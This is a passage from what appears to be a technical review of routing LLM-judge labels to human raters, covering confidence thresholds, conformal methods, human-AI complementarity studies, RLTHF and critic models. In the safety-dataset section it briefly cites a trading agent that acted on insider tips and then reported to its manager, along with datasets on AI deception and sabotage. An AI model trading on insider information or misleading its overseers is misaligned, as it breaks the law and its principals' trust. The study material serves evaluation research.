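The procedure hasn't always worked as well in later tests. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran it with a cascade from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B. With simulated annotators and an 85% target, it succeeded in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, 73.6% on the Reddit summaries, and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

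Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, so that a stricter threshold sometimes leads to more disagreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strict-to-loose test should usually stop at the first threshold with too much disagreement, which would reduce coverage but leave the guarantee intact. When the same cascade used token probabilities, it missed the target on HH-RLHF in all 1,000 runs, far more than the 10% that the guarantee allows. A mismatch between the calibration and test items is one possible cause. It seems wise to check a chosen threshold on fresh labeled items before relying on it.

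Their own solution is to train a small neural network to predict whether a person would agree with the judge, using the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. For Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, this raised AUROC from 0.61 with simulated annotators to 0.71. But success on HH-RLHF rose only to 51.6%, and the method is expensive because the judge has to run once for each set of examples. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 possible sets. At $0.0007 a verdict, roughly the price of a small open model, that is about 11 cents an item, or 40% of the 27 cents a human label costs.

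Badshah and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labeled examples to control error rates without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. A threshold qualifies if, on the calibration set,

disagreements ≤ α × accepted items − 1,

and the developer uses the loosest one that qualifies. In the example with 200 calibration items, every threshold in the table would qualify. At 0.80, for instance, the limit is 0.15 × 150 − 1 = 21.5 and there are 19 disagreements. The developer could then accept 75% of the items instead of 40%.

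However, this limits the error rate only on average over many possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one. In tests with a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs must have exceeded the limit. An average limit may be fine for a company that recalibrates every week, but I would not recommend it for a single dataset with a strict error requirement.

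Coverage again depended heavily on the dataset. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and the same 10% limit, coverage was 93.5% on RewardBench but 58.3% on Chatbot Arena.

### Confidence in newer judges

Judges' stated confidence has become much more useful for routing. Badshah and colleagues tested it on four open models from 2024 and found AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50, including 0.485 for Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, which made it useless for routing. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to state a probability for each label, and those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.894 on their own sample of RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench. The two studies used different prompts and samples, but the gap is too large to be explained by wording alone.

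The wording of a judge's prompt makes some difference to its calibration. Hsiao used a prompt that warned the judge it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both possible answers before deciding. On a set of fact-checking tasks, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Recent models kept their accuracy with the longer prompt, while models from before 2025 lost some. Hsiao also found that, among GPT models, stated confidence had overtaken token probabilities as the better signal on subjective qualities such as relevance. The judges in these tests rated one output at a time, so the results may not fully carry over to preference queries.

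Cheap judges have also become better first stages. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues averaged JEV's probabilities over both response orders and sent pairs to GPT-6 Astra when JEV's confidence fell below 0.9, a threshold they fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, the cascade sent 31.5% to GPT-6 Astra and matched the benchmark labels 93.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra alone matched them 92.5% of the time and cost more than twice as much.

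This doesn't mean that 0.9 is a good threshold for escalating to people. The cascade escalated 65% of the JudgeBench pairs, which is affordable when the second judge costs about a cent per verdict. Sending the same pairs to people at $1.30 per label would cost about a hundred times as much.

Li and colleagues also tested how many labeled items a developer needs to choose a threshold. They first chose the loosest threshold at which the cascade's observed accuracy was no more than two points below GPT-6 Astra's. On other items, the accuracy loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of simulated trials, however many labels they used. When they instead required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the loss exceeded that limit in about 5% of trials with roughly 100 labels. Using separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced that rate to 0.6%. Jung and colleagues' upper bound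 uses the same reasoning, but Li and colleagues compare the cascade with a stronger AI judge instead of with people.

On two new sets of difficult pairs, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, the pessimistic rule set stricter thresholds. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, as it should when its first judge is weak. It matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly but cut the cost by only a quarter.

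Confidence is still unreliable on some kinds of items. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles, but 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborately written. It was 0.57 on pairs that tested whether an answer followed formatting instructions. The worst case was free-form text that judges had to check for false statements without any reference material. JEV matched the human labels on 53.5% of these items with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-5.4 matched only slightly more, 56%, with an average confidence of 0.96. No confidence threshold can help on these items, because the confident verdicts are no more accurate than the others.

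Escalating to another AI judge is also limited because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that on the items where JEV was most confidently wrong, three inexpensive language models gave the same answer as JEV in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. Cascades from JEV to these models were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the thresholds chosen in hindsight, so such cascades mainly save money.

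Item type is sometimes a better guide than confidence for deciding when to call another judge. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used labeled data to find judges that help only on particular types of item, and called them only for those. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading answers, this method had a mean squared error of 0.188, against 0.211 for a cascade that called more judges when confidence was low, but it made 3.5 calls per item instead of 2.5. On difficult math problems, the confidence cascade was slightly better with about the same number of calls.

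Other recent work extends confidence routing beyond choosing between two outputs. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers queries with more than two outputs, where higher confidence no longer reliably means more agreement with people. Its method finds a shortlist that very probably includes the output people prefer, then picks one or abstains. For judges that give ratings, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each rating, and a wide interval indicates low confidence.

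A router can also try to resolve the uncertainty before paying for a human label. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge with low confidence searches the web for evidence and tries again. If its confidence is still too low, the system flags the item for human review. The experiments exclude the flagged items, so the results don't show how accurate the full set of labels would be after human review.

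## How confidence routing performed with real human raters

Confidence routing helps only if people judge the escalated items better than the AI does, and researchers have to hire human raters to test that. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on a single fact-checking task, and routing did better than both the AI and the human raters. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on eight sets of safety-related tasks, and routing barely helped.

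### One fact-checking task

Raters in the first study judged whether individual sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes as evidence and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted replies and kept the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. A group of 475 crowdworkers rated the same sentences without help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

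The AI scored 87.7% and the human majority 80.6%. The router escalated the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, but the routing result depends only on how people did on the escalated sentences. The first row below follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
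| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI was right on about 1,513 of the sentences that the router accepted. On the other 280, people were right about 200 times, compared with 169 for the AI. Sending those 280 to people gave 1,713 correct judgments out of 1,918, or 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain was 1.6 points because people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 14.6% of sentences they judged.

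The AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the doubtful sentences than on the confident ones, while human accuracy was only 11 points lower. Routing worked because of this difference. If human accuracy had fallen as much as the AI's, the AI would still have been more accurate than people on the doubtful sentences, and escalating them would have lowered overall accuracy.

At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences take about 1,540 ratings. At the 68 cents per rating estimated earlier, these would cost about $1,050, or about $35 for each additional correct label. In a later wave of the study, single unassisted raters were right on 67.3% of these sentences, so one rating per sentence would add 19 correct labels for about $190, or $10 each, and bring the total correct to 88.7%. Both costs could be higher in practice, because doubtful sentences probably take longer to check than average ones.

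Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% is probably a little high. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again when people rated the sentences in a third wave. But that wave reused the AI's old verdicts, so if the AI did unusually badly by chance on the sentences just below 0.62, that also inflated the third-wave result.

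Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, setting thresholds on some items and measuring accuracy on others. On factual questions that require a web search, routing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same gain of 1.6 points, but this was only three more correct answers out of 180. Across all 952 test items from eight benchmarks, the best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four items.

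### Eight safety datasets

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 items that called for many kinds of judgment, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent was behaving suspiciously and which answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and three answered it under each of two kinds of AI assistance. In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgments. The researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people have little to correct when the AI is nearly perfect.

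The most common answer among unassisted human raters was right on 62.5% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, and an oracle router would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of one AI model with one group of raters. For each configuration, they reported the routing policy that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favor of routing. Routing was still 0.3 points less accurate on average than using the better of the two sources alone.

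This comparison is harsher than the fact-checking study's because the better source changes from dataset to dataset. On the robot tasks, people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%. A router that chose whichever source was more confident scored 79.3%, one point better than Sonnet but more than five points worse than sending everything to people. The one-point gain might still be useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which source is better.

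The two studies look more alike when confidence routing is compared with the AI alone. In the safety study, a threshold on Sonnet's confidence raised accuracy on the 3,163 test items by 0.7 points, from 67.0% to 67.8% after rounding, but the margin of error includes zero.

| | Fact-checking study | Safety study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One | Eight datasets |
| Human accuracy, all items | 80.6% | 62.5% |
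| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 65.3% |
| Share of items escalated by a threshold | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Gain over the AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Items used to choose the threshold | The test items | Separate items |

People had an advantage of about 7 points on the escalated safety items (the gain divided by the share escalated), compared with 10.8 points on the escalated sentences. With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, the threshold escalated only 1.7% of the items, and the gain was 0.2 points.

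Two other policies gained 0.9 points over Sonnet, but they are of little use to a developer with a tight budget. Both depended on the human raters' confidence or agreement, so the developer would have to buy human answers for every item before deciding which ones to use.

### Why confidence was a weaker guide across many tasks

Shi and colleagues fitted one threshold for each combination of AI model and rater group, and applied it to all eight datasets. This works only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on every dataset. Suppose that when the model's confidence is 0.7, it is right on 85% of cultural questions and 55% of questions about deception. With equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.75 would escalate cultural questions that the model usually gets right, and a threshold of 0.65 would accept its judgments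 on deception, which are little better than guesses.

In the study, the calibration error after rescaling was 0.04–0.09 when the researchers pooled the datasets but 0.14–0.18 within each dataset. A developer labeling a single kind of item would face the larger error. The fact-checking study had only one task, and the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

Separate thresholds would solve only part of the problem, because the confidence ranked answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Xu and colleagues gave their deception tasks a separate threshold, but it didn't help because GPT-5-mini's confidence on them was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.9 for the newer GPT-6 Astra on preference benchmarks, so current models may also do better on these tasks and make fewer mistakes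 for people to correct.

Even a perfect ranking of the AI's answers doesn't show how well people would do on the same items. Shi and colleagues looked at items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and where only Sonnet or only the human raters were right. On cultural questions, people were right on 33 of these items and Sonnet on 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right on 17 and people on 11. Escalating these uncertain items to people would therefore have improved accuracy on the cultural questions but reduced it on the reasoning puzzles.

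Shared mistakes limit what any router can gain. The correlation between Sonnet's correctness and that of the human raters was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they were always right and wrong together. Between Sonnet and Gemini it was 0.60. People could therefore correct more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI model could. On the test items, an oracle would score 79.1% with Sonnet and people, but 74.9% with the two models. Routers gained less than one of the 12 points available with people, so shared mistakes can't be the main reason for their poor results. Shared mistakes matter more in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the AI was 19 points more accurate than people, and people were right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

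The fact-checkers were also more likely than the safety study's raters to be right when the AI was wrong. Single unassisted fact-checkers were right on 61.5% of the escalated sentences that the AI got wrong. In the safety study, the most common human answer was right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only low-confidence items and the tasks had different formats. The fact-checkers chose between two verdicts, so random guessing would correct half of the AI's errors, whereas some of the safety datasets had several options or required a written answer.

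### Showing escalated raters the AI's work

Jain and colleagues tested whether help from the AI improves human ratings by comparing unassisted raters with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 escalated sentences, which are difficult, assisted raters did significantly better than unassisted ones only when they saw the search results and selected quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

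| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, at 84–86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Showing another group two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided this over-reliance on the AI, but accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because raters had so much to read. Offering to double raters' pay if they got at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance.

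Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the search results and quotes. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole dataset from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Part of that rise probably came from practice. The raters in this round could include anyone from the earlier ones, while the 89.3% came from the first wave. In the third wave, with more experienced raters, single unassisted ratings on the 280 sentences were right 74.1% of the time, up 6.8 points, which was slightly more than the gain from the quotes. Routing to these raters gave a total accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotes, an insignificant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the escalated sentences to 70.0%.

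A developer therefore can't rely on a single measurement of human accuracy for years. As raters improve, the best threshold may change, and help that was useful at first can become harmful.

The two kinds of assistance in the safety study showed raters more of the AI's opinion. In the first, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

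Average accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But people became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Where Sonnet was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its candidate answers. Where Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with its divided questions. Accuracy rose where the models were right, but a router gains nothing from a human label that repeats a right answer. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop, but it was so large with both methods that they probably don't explain all of it.

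In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then wrote a report to its manager that mentioned the tips. The reference label for the report was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which gave more support to "deceptive". All three chose "deceptive", but with less confidence than the unassisted raters had in their answer. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for the router to escalate the item to humans, so the unassisted raters would have corrected Sonnet's mistake, while the assisted raters would have repeated it.

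Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this. On 122 test items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing raters its two most likely answers increased their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The improvement was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

### Routing by content and by training

Routing by a question's content might work where routing by confidence doesn't. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a list of the kinds of question on which people had done well in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, including facts that a web search can settle and attempts at social manipulation. The model then read each new question and chose a person or an AI to answer it. This method is cheap and can be used before buying any labels.

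The router didn't improve accuracy. Averaged over the eight datasets, it was 15 points less accurate than the oracle and 1.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini answering every question itself, though the 1.1-point difference is well within chance. It gained 4.6 points on one set of deception questions and lost 6.9 on cultural questions. Its decisions were also unstable. When the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as a mechanical procedure when it chose a person and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

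The trained routers used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, because they needed access to its internal activations. One of them comes close to the ideal of estimating the human advantage directly. Shi and colleagues trained it on 794 questions for which they knew whether Qwen and the human raters had been right. It used Qwen's internal state after reading a question to predict how much better a person would do. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. Among the rest, Qwen correctly answered 36 that people would have got wrong and missed 23 that people would have got right. The router therefore got 13 more answers right than people alone would have, out of more than 3,000, and saved almost none of the human budget.

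Other trained routers estimated whether Qwen's answer was correct. One sent 96% of the robot tasks to people and scored 85.5%, against 84.7% for people alone. Results on the other datasets were mixed, and no trained method consistently beat the better of the two sources, people or Qwen, used alone.

The corrections that routers missed were concentrated in the tasks where a missed error would matter most. On the datasets about unsafe robot tasks, deception and sabotage, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three of these routers: the one that compared how consistent the AI's and the raters' answers were, and both versions of the content-based router. On the other five datasets, only 3–4% were missed by all three.

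Many of these were wrong answers that the AI gave with high confidence. Among robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On 39 unsafe tasks where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. This put its measured confidence at the maximum, so a router that relies on consistency had no basis for escalating those tasks.

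Routers can capture more human corrections by sending more queries to humans, but they also replace more right answers. The content-based router captured 191 corrections of Sonnet's errors that the consistency-based router missed, mainly in cultural questions and choices between replies. It also overrode more of Sonnet's right answers. One router paired with Gemini never chose a human answer, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

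### What carries over to preference queries

Nearly all of these results depend on a reference answer, which contested preference queries don't have. The size of the gains in fact-checking is therefore a poor predictor of the gains on those queries, though it is a better predictor for hard queries where the judgment depends on whether an output is correct.

One of the eight safety datasets consists of preference queries, with 800 pairs of replies from real conversations. The reference label for each pair is the reply that the person in the conversation chose. On the 412 test pairs, the most common answer among three raters matched that person's choice 46.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Gemini and 53.4% for Sonnet. All three figures are within the margin of error of the 50% expected by chance. The raters didn't see the earlier parts of the conversation, which may explain some of the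 difficulty.

An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the raters would still have scored 70.4% on these pairs. A high oracle score on contested items can be mostly noise, so this doesn't necessarily mean that better routing would help much. An oracle choosing between two independent coin tosses would score 75%, since at least one toss is right three times out of four.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. This is true when people report their own preferences, but developers usually pay crowdworkers to stand in for users, and a crowdworker may not know what another user would prefer.

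The preference data gave one hint of a useful routing signal, the similarity of the two replies. When the raters and Sonnet disagreed about nearly identical replies, the raters matched the participant's choice on 42 pairs and Sonnet on 25. On the other pairs where they disagreed, Sonnet led 75 to 28. Sending only the nearly identical pairs to people would have raised accuracy about 4 points above Sonnet's alone, to 57.5%. A developer can measure similarity before buying any labels. However, Shi and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, so it needs testing on new pairs.

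The findings about assistance probably carry over best, because people can copy an AI's opinion whether or not there is a right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this on a subjective task in which 410 annotators chose which themes applied to quotes from community conversations. For quotes about health and vaccination, the majority of five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they hadn't seen the suggestions and 81–87% when they had. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, and the suggestions didn't make them faster.

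The suggestions also changed how common themes appeared to be in the community. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data was assigned to 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4 also appeared to be far better at the task, although its own labels had not changed. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. A developer who shows raters the judge's verdict on escalated preference queries could see a similar jump in agreement and wrongly conclude that the judge no longer needs human labels.

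## Finding the judge's mistakes with a second model

A router that sends queries to human annotators only when the judge's confidence is low will miss the judge's confident mistakes. Developers can instead use a second model to predict which of the judge's labels are wrong. This model can learn the judge's usual pattern and flag labels that don't fit it, or it can act as a critic and review the labels one at a time. Like the judge's confidence, neither method shows whether a human would do better.

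### Labels that don't fit the pattern

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for the judge's mistakes. (This Microsoft group is not the one led by Xu and Dahmani, which tested routing on eight benchmarks.) RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. First, a general-purpose language model labels every pair. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs. The reward margin of a pair is

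score of the output the judge chose − score of the output the judge rejected.

A large positive margin means the reward model scores the judge's chosen output well above the rejected one. A negative margin means it scores the rejected output higher, even though it was trained on the judge's label. This can happen because the reward model learns which features usually separate chosen outputs from rejected ones, rather than just memorizing the labels. Suppose the judge nearly always picks summaries that mention the main problem in a post, but once picks a summary that leaves it out. The reward model will probably score the other summary higher. If most of the judge's labels are right, a label that breaks the pattern is more likely than average to be wrong.

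The developer sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and looks for two sharp changes in the slope of the resulting curve. The first, the elbow, marks the end of the high-margin region, where most labels are right. The second, the knee, marks the start of the region where labels are least accurate. The reflection point is where the margin equals the elbow's margin with the sign reversed. For example, the elbow might be at +2, the knee at +0.3, and the reflection point at −2.

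| Reward margin | Position on the curve | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above +2 | Before the elbow | Keep the judge's label |
| +0.3 to +2 | Between elbow and knee | Keep the label, but train on only some of these pairs |
| −2 to +0.3 | Between knee and reflection point | People label a batch, starting from −2 |
| Below −2 | Beyond the reflection point | Reverse the label automatically |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of +2 means that the reward model gives the judge's choice an 88% chance of being the preferred output. A margin of −2 means a 12% chance. RLTHF reverses the judge's labels on pairs with margins below −2 without human review, because the reward model contradicts them as strongly as it supports the labels at the elbow. This includes pairs where people would disagree.

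The developer then trains a new reward model on the human-labeled pairs and the judge's more reliable labels, and repeats the process. Two settings control the new training set. The back-off ratio determines how far above the knee a pair must be to be included. A higher ratio removes more wrong labels but leaves out more kinds of pairs. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labeled pair appears. Without repetition, the few human labels would have little influence on the model, but with too much, the model overfits to them. Xu and colleagues used four copies of each human-labeled pair and lowered the back-off ratio from 60% in the early rounds to 10% in the later ones, as the labels became more accurate.

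They ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, they bought human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so a round took about 1,600 human labels. After the last round, the reward model labeled the entire dataset, so the human labels affected the final labels only through its training.

### Where the gain came from

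With GPT-4o as the judge, RLTHF raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.7% to 89.6% using human labels for 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, the set of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Accuracy is how often a reward model trained on the labels picked the reference choice on separate test pairs. At $1.30 a label, labeling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for the whole dataset.

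Xu and colleagues' baseline bought the same number of human labels for randomly chosen pairs and kept GPT-4o's labels on the rest. They report that RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as this baseline on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random selection therefore gained only about one point of accuracy on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method in an ablation, and the results suggest that choosing the right pairs was not what made the difference. The ablation used GPT-4o mini as the judge and ran for five rounds.

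| Version | HH-RLHF, start → end | TL;DR, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% → 75.7% | 74.7% → 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.0% → 75.8% | 74.7% → 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 75.0% → 87.7% | 74.7% → 83.7% |

Targeting alone gained 0.8 points on HH-RLHF and 1.3 on TL;DR, about as little as random selection gained in the main test. The large gains appeared only when the developer also repeated the human labels and dropped doubtful AI labels. The random-selection baseline used neither step, so we can't tell how much of RLTHF's lead comes from its choice of pairs. A fairer baseline would apply both steps to randomly chosen pairs.

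In the other tests, working in several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than buying all the human labels at once. Small batches had no clear advantage over larger ones, so Xu and colleagues suggest about two rounds. Concentrating the human labels on half or a quarter of the dataset worked better than spreading them over all of it, although an eighth was probably too small. As the judge, GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR, but with human labels on 10% of the pairs, the gap was at most 0.4 points on either dataset.

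### What stood in for the human labels

The annotators in these experiments were simulated. When RLTHF requested a label, it received the human label already in the dataset, so nobody labeled any new pairs. But Xu and colleagues had edited the labels first (Appendix C). They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the experiments treated the edited labels as the truth.

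Xu and colleagues did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors. They explain that these errors are hard to separate from the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the original labels would have penalized the method unfairly. They also expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label. That is plausible, but a developer who hires people will still get some wrong or disputed labels on the difficult pairs, and RLTHF will put four copies of each into the next training set.

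The editing also made the task easier. A reward model selected which labels to keep, so the edited labels follow patterns that a reward model can learn. A model that matched every edited label on HH-RLHF would match only 75% of the original human labels. The 89.6% therefore measures agreement with the edited labels, and agreement with the original ones would probably be much lower.

This changes how to interpret a result that beats full human annotation. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model on each set of labels. They calculated these win rates by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's outputs with those of the same model before DPO.

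| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels plus random edited human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All edited human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The fourth row is the paper's "human" baseline. RLTHF beat it by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR, and beat the original labels by more. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over the edited labels is fairly small.

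The lead over the original labels is larger, but RLTHF indirectly used all of them, because its edited labels for 6% of the pairs came from a reward model trained on human labels for every pair. A developer starting with unlabeled data wouldn't have that model, so the results don't show that 6% of the usual human effort would match full human annotation. They do suggest that consistent labels train a better model than noisy ones, at least according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison with random selection is less affected, because both methods used edited labels.

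### Asking a critic

The second model, or critic, needs no training. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes annotation with critical thinking (ACT), in which one model labels every item and a critic uses the item and its label to estimate the probability that the label is wrong. People then review the labels with the highest estimated probability of error, as many as the budget allows.

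Lin and colleagues tried several ways of asking the critic how likely a label was to be wrong. The critic could state an error probability directly, reason step by step first, choose a level from 1 ("correct") to 5 ("incorrect"), or examine the first model's reasoning for its label. With open models, the researchers could also ask whether the label was wrong and use the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Step-by-step reasoning worked best on four of six datasets. It helped critics more consistently than the models that assigned the labels, perhaps because finding a mistake depends more on explicit argument than labeling does.

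The developer then needs a rule for turning error probabilities into a list of items to review. The paper compares three, where B is the number of labels people can review and e is the critic's error probability for an item:

- Normalization reviews each label with probability B × e / (sum of e over all labels).
- Exponential weighting reviews it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(e − α))). The developer sets α, the error probability at which a label has an even chance of review, and β, which controls how sharply that chance rises.
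- Thresholding reviews every label whose e is above a cutoff, and no others.

Suppose people can review 100 of 1,000 labels. The critic gives 100 labels an 80% chance of being wrong and the other 900 a 10% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 170 labels are wrong, and the rules would find the following numbers of them on average (with α = 0.57 and β = 10).

| Rule | Reviewed among the suspicious 100 | Reviewed among the other 900 | Wrong labels found |
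|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 90 | 17 |
| Normalization | 47 | 53 | 43 |
| Exponential weighting | 91 | 8 | 74 |
| Thresholding | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Normalization spends over half the budget on labels that are probably right, because there are so many of them. Lin and colleagues recommend thresholding because it is easy to fit to a budget. The developer should still have people check a small random sample of the other 900 labels.

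The tests covered image classification, emotion and irony in tweets, and yes-or-no questions about medical scans. GPT-4o assigned the labels. Lin and colleagues set the review budget equal to the number of wrong labels, so a perfect critic would have found all of them. The counts below follow from the false alarms they report on three of the tasks.

| Task | Wrong labels | Found by random review | Found with GPT-4o as critic | Found with the best other critic |
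|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets | 586 | 106 | 284 | 287 |
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |
| Medical scans | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |

The critics did much better than random review on emotion and medical scans, but even there at least 40% of the wrong labels remained after people had reviewed enough items to fix them all, had the critics picked the right ones. A larger budget helps, though with diminishing returns.

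Irony is arguably the closest of these tasks to a preference query, since it depends on tone and readers can disagree about it. On this task, GPT-4o found 39% of its own mistakes, compared with 34% expected from random review. A different model found 53%. That is a good reason to use a different model as the critic, although this one was picked as the best of five after the results were in. For a new task, the paper recommends testing several models on a small set of human-labeled items, then using the most accurate to assign the labels and the second most accurate to criticize them.

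These experiments didn't test ACT on preference pairs. For subjective tasks, Lin and colleagues suggest that the critic could score or rank the outputs instead of looking for errors. It would then work much like a second judge, and the developer would escalate the pairs on which the two disagree.

### Mistakes that both models make

A second model can't find a mistake that it would make itself. This seriously limits RLTHF's first reward model, whose only training on the task comes from the judge's labels. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer nearly every time, and the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The judge's wrong labels then have high margins wherever the longer answer is much longer, and RLTHF accepts them. If the judge correctly picks a short answer over a long one, that label has a very low margin, and RLTHF may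 reverse it.

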